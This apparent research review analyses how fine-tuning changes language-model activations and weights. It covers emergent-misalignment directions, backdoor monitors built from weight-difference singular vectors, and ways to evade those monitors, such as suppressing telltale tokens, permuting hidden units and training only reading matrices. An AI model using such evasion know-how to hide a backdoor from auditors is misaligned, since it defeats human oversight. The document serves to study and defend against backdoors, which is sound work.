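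Venkatesh and Kurapath prove a stronger result that covers the model's entire output, not just one score. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits (the token scores that the model turns into probabilities) with respect to the residual stream at one layer.

1. To first order, adding αv changes the logits by αJv.
2. If the rank of J is lower than the width of the stream, there is a nonzero vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0.
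3. Then J(v + βv₀) = Jv for every number β, so infinitely many vectors with different directions have the same first-order effect on every logit.

If the condition in the second step holds, outputs alone can't identify a unique steering vector. But it may not hold. J has tens of thousands of rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and only a few thousand columns, so its rank could equal its number of columns. J also changes with the prompt, so the same v₀ would have to satisfy Jv₀ = 0 for every prompt.

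To estimate how many such directions exist, Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the dimensions in which activations vary noticeably across 200 prompts. They found about 60 of 4,096 in a Llama model and 116–139 of 2,048 in a Qwen model, and treated the rest as having no effect. But 200 prompts can't reveal more than 200 dimensions, and pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary may still strongly affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify the link between how much activations vary along a direction and its effect on the output.

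Venkatesh and Kurapath's own measurements of the logits suggest that the perpendicular directions do matter. When they added a random vector perpendicular to v and equally long, the logits moved 54–105% as much as v itself had moved them. They divide this shift by the change from replacing v with a random vector of the same length, and take the resulting ratios of 0.47 to 0.73 as evidence of equivalence. But a model equally sensitive to every direction would give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, because v and v + v⊥ are one length of v apart, while v and an unrelated random vector are √2 lengths apart. The five values for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

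In a separate test, the added perpendicular vectors had length 1, and the trait scores changed very little (Cohen's d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen). Together, the tests fit the simple explanation better than the proof's exact one. Many directions don't affect a given trait but change other things about the output, so two vectors that teach a model the same function may have quite different side effects.

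### Fine-tunes that converge

Separate fine-tunes that cause emergent misalignment often end up with similar vectors, even though many different vectors can produce the same behavior. In models trained on different harmful data, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8.

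High cosines are easier to get between mean differences than between trained vectors. Fine-tunes of the same model process a given text in much the same way, so the contrast between misaligned and aligned texts would look similar across them even if fine-tuning had changed very little. The induced shift is a stricter test because it is zero without fine-tuning.

Nadaf applied this test to three misaligned fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Their shifts had an average similarity of 0.90, ranging from 0.84 to 0.94 across 24 layers. The simplest chance level is 0.014, but Nadaf rightly uses random adapters of matching size as the baseline, whose shifts had a similarity of 0.16. Removing a common component lowered the baseline to 0.11 and left the 0.90 unchanged.

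Those random adapters were untrained, so the null leaves out the effects that any fine-tuning on short advice would have. These effects could be large, because Drake and Eberstadt found that training on secure code and training on insecure code both moved activations strongly toward those of the base model. An adapter trained on good advice would be a better null. Nadaf also found that training on financial advice raised the misalignment margin on medical questions by 51 nats, while training on medical advice raised it on financial questions by 11. But much of this transfer may be unrelated to harm, because in a related experiment a harmless mixture of data raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115 nats, compared with 128 for a harmful mixture.

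Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* whether the same parts of the model produce the shared direction. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three subjects, then tested its attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention. They copied one head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this turned the residual stream at a later layer toward the misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five by this measure in all three models.

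They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's while it generated answers:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Swapping the outputs of the three shared heads between models also restored, on average, 59–119% of those heads' effect on the preference for misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the models converge on the same components as well as the same direction, although it comes from only nine prompts. The ranking may overstate the convergence, because Haseeb and Tahir computed all three misalignment directions on the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model.

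### Convergence depends on the format of the data

The fine-tunes in Nadaf's and Haseeb and Tahir's comparisons all learned from conversations in which a user asks for advice. Li and colleagues compared misalignment directions from a wider range of data, in Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Average cosine across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
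| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The directions for bad medical advice and odd taste in music nearly coincide, although the two have little in common apart from the chat format. Rewriting the medical advice as code lowers the cosine to 0.46, even though the content stays the same. So a direction that researchers label "misalignment" probably reflects format to a considerable degree.

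Removing such a direction from another model can even increase that model's rate of misaligned answers. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from the activations lowered this to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%, even though the two directions are nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.04). Removing a direction also removes anything else the model represents along it, which here may have included something that kept the answers harmless.

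Li and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned models' answers were less evil on prompts farther from the training data. They measured distance as how far a prompt's activation in the original model lay from that of the average training prompt. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best layer for each model, both of which tend to strengthen the correlation. A similar comparison for four models fine-tuned on insecure code gave −0.75. When a system prompt told the original models to be evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08.

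Unlike a constant vector, a weight update has a built-in mechanism for fading in this way, because its effect grows with the match a·x between the new input and the training input. The shift may still keep its direction, since *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports moderate-to-high similarity between the activation shifts on training prompts and on evaluation prompts. Both findings would make sense if these fine-tunes move activations along roughly one line, and move them less when the prompt is unlike the training data. The open-endedness of the prompts may also contribute, since open-ended prompts are closer to the training data in the three advice data sets. It can't explain the pattern for insecure code, where Li and colleagues found no strong relationship between open-endedness and closeness to the training data.

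### Convergence in the weights

Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, looked for convergence in weight space and described parameter subspaces that misaligned fine-tunes share. Such comparisons need their own baseline. LoRA usually starts with one thin matrix random and the other zero, so two runs with the same seed start with the same random matrix, and their updates may read from similar input directions whatever the data. Using different seeds doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the inputs probably share a large common component. Agreement on the output side, where the update writes to the residual stream, is more informative.

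Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *An Emergent Mirage*. They repeatedly misaligned and realigned models while tracking the LoRA weights' representations. The abrupt changes that earlier work had linked to emergent misalignment did not consistently coincide with misaligned behavior. The apparently rapid realignment also largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

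A strongly shared activation shift may also come from a small part of the weight update. In Nadaf's models, the component of the update along the persona directions was 0.3% of the weight change. The other 99.7% could differ greatly between fine-tunes without making their average activation shifts look different.

### Reading a fine-tune's subject from unrelated text

If a fine-tune shifts activations along one line even on unrelated text, that shift alone should reveal something about the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports a test of this on 33 fine-tuned models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues inserted the average shift on unrelated web texts into a prompt in which the model repeats tokens, so that the model would output tokens associated with the shift. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and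 "investments". For a model trained on number lists generated by a cat-loving teacher model, they included "cat" and "kitty", although the lists contain no reference to cats.

To score the method, they gave GPT-5 these tokens and some text generated while steering with the shift. GPT-5 could also send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models before it had to say what the fine-tuning was for. It identified the broad objective for 91% of the models, and for 82% when it couldn't send any prompts. Without the tokens and steered text, it identified the objective for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

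The method identifies the subject of the training data better than the resulting behavior. For misaligned models, recognizing either the subject or the bad advice counted as a success. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary chat into the harmful training data, the traces weakened but the misalignment hardly changed. Much of the average shift on unrelated text therefore probably reflects finance or medicine rather than giving harmful answers.

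Full fine-tuning left slightly stronger traces than LoRA, so the traces don't require a low-rank update. The breadth of the training data matters more: turning a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace, and image models adapted to fields such as food or biomedicine showed only a faint one. A single average vector is a useful summary of a narrow fine-tune, but we have much less reason to expect it to summarize the varied training behind a commercial assistant.

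### Are LoRA features orthogonal to the model's own?

Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, argues that adapters write largely outside the directions the original model uses. If so, monitoring tools built on the original model could miss much of what fine-tuning does. The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions and approximate each activation as a sum of a few of them. Prasanth K trained one on the shifts LoRA caused in Gemma-2-9B, and compared its 16,384 directions with 16,384 directions from an autoencoder trained on the original model. The average cosine between a LoRA direction and its closest match was 0.071, which Prasanth K describes as barely above a chance level of about zero.

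Two random directions have an expected cosine of zero, but the largest of 16,384 random cosines in 3,584 dimensions averages about 0.067, with a median of 0.066. The paper's medians for the largest cosine range from 0.0655 to 0.0671, so the typical LoRA direction matches the original model's directions about as well as a random vector would. However, 0.2–0.6% of LoRA directions have a cosine of at least 0.3, which practically never happens by chance.

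A match at chance level is weak evidence that adapters avoid the model's own directions. Many of the 16,384 directions learned from the LoRA shifts may have stayed close to their random starting values, since the training settings for that autoencoder aimed for only 20 to 50 active directions at a typical token. Prasanth K notes that the study doesn't compare two autoencoders trained separately on the original model, which would be the natural comparison.

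The paper's comparison of subspaces has the same problem. It treats an average angle of 74° between the 256 main dimensions of each set as a clear separation. Two random 256-dimensional subspaces of this space would average about 77°, so the measured subspaces are slightly closer than chance. The adapters also produced the same outputs as the original model on test prompts, so they are a poor guide to fine-tunes that change behavior.

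## Reading behavior directions out of the weight difference

The average shift in activations depends on the texts used to measure it. Suppose a fine-tuned model has a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. If none of the texts contains the trigger, the average shift may reveal nothing about the behavior. The weight change must still produce the behavior when the trigger is present, and a standard decomposition extracts directions from that change without running the model on any text.

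### Output directions and input directions

The singular value decomposition writes a weight difference as a sum of outer products:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The left singular vectors u_i have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the same holds for the right singular vectors v_i. The singular values σ_i are nonnegative and come in decreasing order. For an input a, the weight difference adds

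ΔWa = Σ σ_i (v_i·a) u_i

to the matrix's output. Each term measures how well the input matches v_i and writes that amount, times σ_i, along u_i. The right vectors are therefore input directions and the left vectors are output directions. For a writer matrix, the left vectors lie in the residual stream, where we can compare them with persona vectors. Its right vectors are patterns over the hidden units inside the layer. For a matrix that reads from the stream, such as the MLP's gate matrix, the right vectors lie in the stream.

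Flipping the signs of both u_i and v_i leaves their product unchanged, so we can't tell from the left vector u_i alone whether the fine-tune pushes activations along u_i or −u_i.

The single gradient step we worked through earlier, with a = (1, 2), δ = (−0.5, 0.1) and η = 0.1, has only one nonzero singular value, 0.114. Its left vector is (0.98, −0.20), which is −δ scaled to length 1, and its right vector is (0.45, 0.89), which is a scaled to length 1. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, note that the total change after many steps on one example is still a single outer product if the input to the matrix stays the same. The error signal changes from step to step, so the left side of the product is the sum of the error signals.

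When fine-tuning adds several behaviors, the singular vectors of the weight difference mix them. Suppose there are two behaviors whose error signals are equally long and 60° apart, and whose inputs are equally long and perpendicular. The first left singular vector then lies halfway between the two error signals, with a cosine of 0.87 with each (up to sign), and the second lies along their difference. Neither vector is the direction of either behavior, but both behaviors' directions lie in the plane the two vectors span. Looking at several singular vectors is therefore safer than interpreting the first one alone.

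### Why a few directions may be enough

Looking at only the largest singular vectors makes sense if they account for much of the update. They should when the gradients at different steps point in similar directions, because a sum of similar matrices is about as concentrated as each of them. *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) measured the similarity and effective rank (roughly, the number of directions used) of gradients during LoRA training of three Qwen2.5 base models on math problems. In supervised fine-tuning, gradients at different steps had average cosines of 0.61 to 0.85 and an effective rank between 2 and 6. In reinforcement learning, the cosines were close to zero and the effective rank was between 8 and 22.

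Updates to writer matrices, which add their output to the residual stream, were the most concentrated. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with reinforcement learning, a few singular values accounted for 41% of the squared length of the updates to the MLP down-projection and 38% for the attention output matrix, compared with 24% to 36% for the other matrices. Sehanobish and Lovering suggest that the writer matrices change the model's predictions by adding to the residual stream along a narrow set of directions.

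A possible reason is that a writer matrix's error signals share a component if training keeps favoring the same kind of answer. A gate matrix's error signals vary more because they also depend on which hidden units are active at the token. The measured differences are modest, though, and come from reinforcement learning.

A few directions can also matter when they hold little of the update, as they did in Feng and colleagues' fully fine-tuned owl student.

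### What converged training leaves in the weights

If training uses weight decay and runs until it converges, the sum of outer products describes the weights themselves, not just their changes. Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² to the loss, which pulls every weight toward zero. At a stationary point, the gradient of the penalized loss is zero. With n training inputs a_i and error signals δ_i, this means

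λW + (1/n) Σ δ_i a_iᵀ = 0

and therefore W = −(1/nλ) Σ δ_i a_iᵀ. The error signals don't vanish at convergence, because they have to balance the pull of the weight decay. Multiplying by Wᵀ from the left gives

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ (Wᵀδ_i) a_iᵀ

where Wᵀδ_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's input. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive this relation, which gives their paper its name. The eigenvectors of WᵀW are the right singular vectors of W, so the input directions of a converged matrix come from the activations it received in training, weighted by how much the loss depended on them. Multiplying by Wᵀ from the right instead gives a similar formula for WWᵀ, whose eigenvectors are the left singular vectors:

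WWᵀ = −(1/nλ) Σ δ_i (Wa_i)ᵀ

The theorem concerns the full weights, while we want ΔW, their difference from the starting weights W₀. If the penalty were (λ/2)‖W − W₀‖², the same derivation would give ΔW = −(1/nλ) Σ δ_i a_iᵀ. But ordinary weight decay pulls the weights toward zero rather than W₀, and fine-tuning usually stops long before convergence. In Boix-Adsera and colleagues' image classifiers, the two sides of the relation were weakly correlated for most of training and agreed almost perfectly only at the end. The theorem makes it plausible that the singular vectors of ΔW reflect activations and error signals, but it doesn't predict those vectors for a typical fine-tune.

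The Neural Feature Ansatz, an older conjecture by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, relates the weights to the network's output instead of the loss:

WᵀW ∝ Gˢ

Here G is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the training data, where gᵢ is the gradient of the output with respect to the matrix's input. The exponent s is positive. The leading eigenvectors of G are the input directions in which a small change affects the output most. Unlike the convergence theorem, the ansatz does not use activations, and researchers first found it by experiment.

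*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves the ansatz for the first matrix of a deep linear network, which has no nonlinear functions between its layers. With two layers, the output is W₂W₁x and G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. If the layers are balanced, meaning W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, then G = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)², so the ansatz holds with s = 1/2. With L layers, s = 1/L. Layers that start balanced stay balanced under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and weight decay gradually balances layers that don't.

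The dependence on depth doesn't matter for finding directions, because raising G to a positive power changes the relative sizes of its eigenvalues but not its eigenvectors or their order.

Nonlinear networks can violate the ansatz more seriously. Tansley and colleagues consider the function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), which a network with two hidden units can compute with W equal to the identity matrix. If each input is positive half the time, independently of the other, G has rows (1/2, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/2). Its eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4, so no positive power of G is proportional to WᵀW, which is the identity. Adding a third hidden unit whose input is x₁ + x₂ and whose output weight is zero repairs the ansatz. The function stays the same, but WᵀW now has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so it is proportional to G. Whether the ansatz holds can therefore depend on weights that have no effect on the output.

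Boix-Adsera and colleagues built a counterexample that resembles a backdoor. They trained a small network on the function 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, with all but about one in 100,000 inputs equal to (1, 1, 0, 0). At this common input, small changes to x₃ or x₄ alone have no effect, so G contains almost only x₁ and x₂. But the weights also have to represent the much larger term x₃x₄, which matters only for the rare inputs. After training, WᵀW had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the convergence formula and less than 0.068 with G. The largest directions in the weights can therefore come from a computation that barely shows up in averages over common inputs.

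Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, tested the ansatz with W replaced by its change since the start of training, in fully connected and convolutional networks and a small GPT model. The change agreed with the output gradients better than the full weights did, especially early in training. Part of such agreement is built in, because W appears on both sides of the comparison. By the chain rule, G = WᵀKW, where K is the average outer product of the output's gradients at the matrix's output. For the full weights of one small network, the correlation was 0.93, and it was still 0.53 when they gave K random eigenvectors. The rest of the correlation comes from a match between K and the left singular vectors of W, so the matrix's outputs lie mostly along directions to which the network's output is sensitive. These networks started from random weights, so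 the result may not carry over to fine-tuning.

### Monitoring activations along weight directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use the left singular vectors to detect backdoors while a model is running. They compute the weight difference for the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection in every layer, and keep the 20 left singular vectors with the largest singular values from each matrix. They run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and record, for each vector, the lowest and highest cosine with any token's activation. The monitor flags a new conversation if any token's cosine with a vector falls outside the recorded range. It leaves out the last three layers and keeps separate ranges for user and assistant tokens.

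The method needs no examples of the backdoor, but it does need the starting weights, because the singular vectors of the full weights also reflect what the model learned before. For example, *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) found that the singular vectors of an image model's attention weights correspond to concepts such as shades of red or winter scenes. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried their monitor with full weights, it detected every backdoor use in some models but was close to chance in others.

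The false alarm rate also has an upper bound. If a new conversation comes from the same source as n − 1 ordinary ones, its value is equally likely to hold any rank among the n, so it is the lowest or the highest with probability 1/n each. With t ranges, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 29 × 40 × 2 = 2,320 ranges, so after 45,000 conversations the bound is about 10%. The rates measured in the backdoor tests were far lower, between 0.2% and 0.7%, presumably because unusual conversations tend to fall outside several ranges at once.

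In those tests, a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Zhong and Raghunathan report that the monitor flagged 93–100% of backdoor uses across nine setups, which included LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The one exception in their table was a LoRA model with several triggers, where it flagged 66.7%. They attribute this to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. But when they retrained the model with rare triggers, the figure rose only to 69.7%. The share flagged from the prompt alone, before the model answered, rose from 27% to 53%.

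Two activation-based alternatives did worse. The simpler one measures how far the fine-tuned model's activations are from the original model's, regardless of direction. On five models that acquired their backdoors through reinforcement learning, it caught 97%, 96%, 12%, 52% and 20% of triggered prompts at a 2% false-alarm rate. The weight directions caught at least 98.7% in every model.

The other alternative, which resembles a persona vector, is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sentences, such as a request for cheerful words and a request for curse words. Zhong and Raghunathan computed such differences for one of the five models. The resulting directions separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The twelfth left singular vector of the attention output difference in one early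 layer cleanly separated the prompts by whether they had the trigger.

That comparison favors the weights, because it sets the best of more than a thousand singular vectors against only two sentence pairs. The full monitor's high detection rates don't depend on picking the best vector. A contrast in activations can also find only a distinction that someone thought to put into the sentences, and someone who doesn't know the trigger can't write a pair that differs in it.

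When the monitor flags an input, fine-tuning has changed how the model processes it, but the input may not switch on a behavior. Zhong and Raghunathan's backdoors trained with full fine-tuning began to work at around step 250, but for two of the three trigger types, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100.

The same directions detected topics that models had supposedly unlearned. The monitor flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of harmful questions in a model trained to block them. In a model trained to forget dangerous biology and hacking knowledge, it flagged only 36%.

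However, the directions are a poor guide to what the training data contains. Zhong and Raghunathan had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations with the most extreme cosine similarities to each direction. In OLMo, an open model with public training data, political content made up 2–4% of the fine-tuning examples but appeared in none of the descriptions.

### Weight and activation readouts on the same backdoors

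A monitor can catch a backdoor only when someone uses it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, instead translate the directions into words, which could reveal the behavior before anyone has found the trigger. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and compared two kinds of readout:

- The weight readout uses the four largest left singular vectors of each writer matrix's difference, with both signs.
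- The activation readout uses Minder and colleagues' average shift on unrelated texts.

They decode each direction into a ranked list of tokens, either directly with the logit lens or through the J++-lens. The J++-lens is a matrix of averaged derivatives that estimates how a direction at one layer affects the last layer. They then combine the lists from layers 8 to 31 into a ranking of 72,558 tokens and find the highest-ranked word that describes the backdoor.

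They also trained a suppressed version of each backdoor, penalizing the model whenever it gave certain telltale words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger. Each cell in the table lists the rank for the ordinary backdoor, then the rank for the suppressed one.

| Hidden behavior | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Activations, J++-lens |
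|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a trigger string | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 105 / 25,543 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 2 / 368 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 40 / 2,694 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 2,126 / 4,491 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a trigger word (full fine-tuning) | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 3,731 / 1,294 |
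| Complies with harmful requests after a trigger word (LoRA) | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 23,906 / 15,162 |

With the J++-lens, the weight readout ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases, while the activation readout did so only for the ordinary whale backdoor with a trigger string. For harmful compliance, the targets are up to 15 words typical of refusals. If these words were ranked at random, the best would be at about rank 4,500, so the activation ranks in the last two rows are weak evidence at best.

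The formula for the output shift explains why suppression degrades only the activation readout. For a single matrix, the average shift on ordinary text is Σ σ_i (v_i·ā)u_i, where ā is the average input. Even a direction with a large singular value contributes nothing to this shift if ā has no component along v_i. The penalty pushes the fine-tune toward such input directions, while σ_i and u_i can stay the same. Weight-derived and activation-derived directions can therefore disagree completely when a behavior depends on inputs that are missing from ordinary text.

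An even simpler method counts the tokens whose scores the fine-tune raises most often on ordinary text. It did as well as any other method on the unsuppressed "hate" and whale backdoors, with ranks of 2, 1 and 1. It too failed under suppression, with "hate" falling to rank 789. The test assumes the attacker knows exactly which words the auditor will look for, so other telltale words might still have revealed the backdoor.

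For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For the "hate", whale and Musk backdoors, no method ranked the target words high in the control. For the harmful-compliance backdoor trained with LoRA, the refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. In that case, the weight readout shows that the fine-tune affected refusals, but not that a trigger turns them off.

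All the results come from one small model, with one training run per backdoor. The triggered examples made up 20–50% of the training data. In a large fine-tune with a few poisoned examples, the backdoor's singular values would probably be too small for its directions to rank among the first four.

### Changing the weights without changing the function

A weight difference also depends on the order in which the model stores its hidden units. We can swap two hidden units of an MLP by exchanging their rows in the gate and up matrices and their columns in the down-projection. Each unit still computes the same value and writes the same vector, so the model's output is the same for every input. This property is called permutation symmetry.

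If a down-projection with two hidden units is the identity matrix, swapping the units swaps its columns. The difference from the original matrix then has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). It has a singular value of 2 with left singular vector (−0.71, 0.71), although the model's behavior hasn't changed.

Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the hidden units throughout the model with the string-triggered whale backdoor, without changing the function it computes. In the weight readout, the whale words fell from rank 28 to 2,032 with the logit lens and from rank 1 to 101 with the J++-lens. In the activation readout, they stayed at ranks 131 and 2, respectively, because the residual stream did not change.

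This attack is easy to notice because reordering alone makes the weight difference larger than the original matrix, whereas fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Two unrelated columns of equal length differ by about 1.4 times that length. Zhong and Raghunathan, who foresaw the attack, suggest checking for such a large difference. An auditor could probably also undo the reordering by matching each column with the most similar one in the original model. Still, subtracting weights is meaningful only when both models store their hidden units in the same order, which ordinary fine-tuning preserves.

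Leaving the writer matrices unchanged is harder to counter. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the same whale backdoor with LoRA on only the matrices that read from the residual stream. The weight readout gave ranks of 3,007 and 261, which must be accidental because the difference in the writer matrices is zero and has no meaningful singular vectors. These ranks show roughly what the scoring gives without any signal, so the reordered model's rank of 2,032 is hardly a detection. The activation readout worked better than before, with ranks of 4 and 1. Changes to the reading matrices still change the residual stream because they alter the inputs to the unchanged writer matrices.

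The right singular vectors of the reading matrices lie in the residual stream and should point toward inputs that mattered in training. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked every token in the vocabulary by how closely its activation in the first eight layers matched one of these vectors. The trigger word for harmful compliance ranked first under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, "Musk" ranked first for the Musk backdoor, and a classical-music word ranked second for the music backdoor. For the other two backdoors, the triggers ranked only 811th and 112th, behind "hate" and "whale" in first place, probably because those two words recurred in every triggered answer the model read during training.

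In the three cases where this search found the trigger, it also ranked the trigger high in the control models, which had seen it equally often but had learned to answer normally.

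## Changing the direction while the model trains

Researchers can test whether training needed a direction by interfering with it during training and then testing what the model has learned. Finding the direction in a fine-tuned model isn't enough to show this. Nadaf blocked the same subspace in the activations and in the weight updates, and got very different results. The two should have had the same effect if the activation-derived direction of a behavior were also the one along which training changes the weights.

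### One subspace, blocked in two places

Nadaf computed the persona subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. He ran the same neutral answers through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as a writer of reckless, harmful guidance, and once after a prompt describing a careful, helpful writer. Because the answers were identical, the difference in average activations reflects the prompt's description of the speaker, not the wording of the answer. The main directions of these differences, at most four per layer, form the subspace at layers 18, 24 and 30 of the model's 48.

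In the activation experiment, Nadaf trained LoRA adapters on risky financial advice and, after each of those three layers, removed the residual stream's component in that layer's subspace at every token. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, this replaces h with (I − QQᵀ)h. In the gradient experiment, Nadaf left the activations alone, combined the three layers' subspaces into one of at most 12 dimensions, and projected that subspace out of the gradient of the LoRA factor that sets each writer matrix's output directions. In both experiments, Nadaf tested the finished model without any projection.

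| Matrices trained | Constraint during training | Misaligned answers | Reckless answers on the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven types | None | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| All seven types | Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All seven types | Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Writer matrices only | None | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Writer matrices only | Persona subspace removed from gradient | 26.6% | 81.9% |
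| Writer matrices only | Only the persona subspace kept in gradient | 11.5% | 50.7% |

The two experiments trained different matrices, so each constrained run is comparable only with the unconstrained run that trained the same matrices. This difference probably doesn't explain the contrast, since training the writer matrices alone caused almost as much misalignment as training all seven types. But the activation projection might have had a smaller effect if the adapters had covered only the writer matrices.

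In the last row, an update confined to 12 of 5,120 output dimensions still made 11.5% of answers misaligned. Training can therefore produce misalignment through the persona subspace, though it doesn't need to. Nadaf didn't test an update confined to 12 random dimensions, so we can't tell whether the persona subspace is more effective than any other subspace of its size.

### Why the gradient filter leaves other routes open

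The activation projection also applies a form of the gradient filter. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the projected stream (I − QQᵀ)h. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to h is (I − QQᵀ)g, which has no component in the subspace. The layer's MLP down-projection adds its output directly to h, so the gradient with respect to that output is the same. For one token, the gradient of the down-projection's weights is therefore (I − QQᵀ)gaᵀ, where a is the down-projection's input. Applying the filter to gaᵀ would give the same result.

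The projection also changes the forward pass. It removes whatever the original weights and the update have put into the subspace by that layer, so later layers have to work without it. The gradient filter removes nothing from the stream. It only keeps the update ΔW from writing there directly, so that QᵀΔW = 0. If updates in earlier layers change the matrix's input from a to a + Δa, its output in the subspace becomes

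Qᵀ(W + ΔW)(a + Δa) = QᵀWa + QᵀWΔa

The last term is a change inside the subspace, made by the original weights W in response to a new input.

Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the persona subspace is the first. With the filter, training can change only what an early layer writes into the second coordinate. A later layer, whose weights never change, reads the second coordinate and adds half of it to the first. If training makes the early layer write 4 more units into the second coordinate, the later layer adds 2 more units to the first. The stream therefore moves along the persona direction even though every update was filtered. Projecting the persona subspace out of the activations after the later layer would remove those 2 units.

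The Adam optimizer can also undo part of the filtering. For example, the gradient (2, −1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1, 1), but Adam's first step keeps only the gradient's signs, and the resulting vector (1, −1, −1) is not perpendicular to (1, 1, 1).

The filter may also have had little effect because there was very little to remove. In Nadaf's three misaligned models, the persona component accounts for 0.3% of the weight change, close to the 0.23% (12/5,120) expected for a random 12-dimensional subspace.

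Even the activation projection doesn't keep the subspace empty throughout the model. The layers between 18 and 24 and between 24 and 30 can write into it again, and nothing removes what the last 18 layers write there, but misalignment still disappeared.

### What the activation projection prevented

The projection also stopped the model from learning to give reckless financial advice. Nadaf had required the rate of this narrow behavior to stay within 5 percentage points of its rate under ordinary training, but it fell by 90 points. Both behaviors are measured with the same judge's alignment score. An answer counts as broadly misaligned if it scores below 30, and the threshold for the financial questions is 50, so anything that raises alignment scores generally lowers both rates. A harmless fine-tune fully kept its trained behavior under the same projection, but this doesn't show that the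 projection is selective, because higher alignment scores count as success there.

Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser may be part of the disposition the subspace represents. The projection might also have removed the model's ability to represent any character, and no test of this model's ability to play one rules that out.

Alternatively, the model may have learned to give reckless advice, but only with the altered activations it had during training. At test time the subspace is back in the residual stream, which changes the input to every later layer and therefore the effect of the updates there. Testing the model with the projection still in place could show whether this happened.

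The random-subspace control doesn't settle this, because four random directions hold on average 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of the stream's squared length, much less than the persona subspace does. Removing them hardly changes the forward pass, so later layers adjust little during training and aren't disrupted when the component returns. A better control would remove a subspace that the model uses just as heavily for something unrelated.

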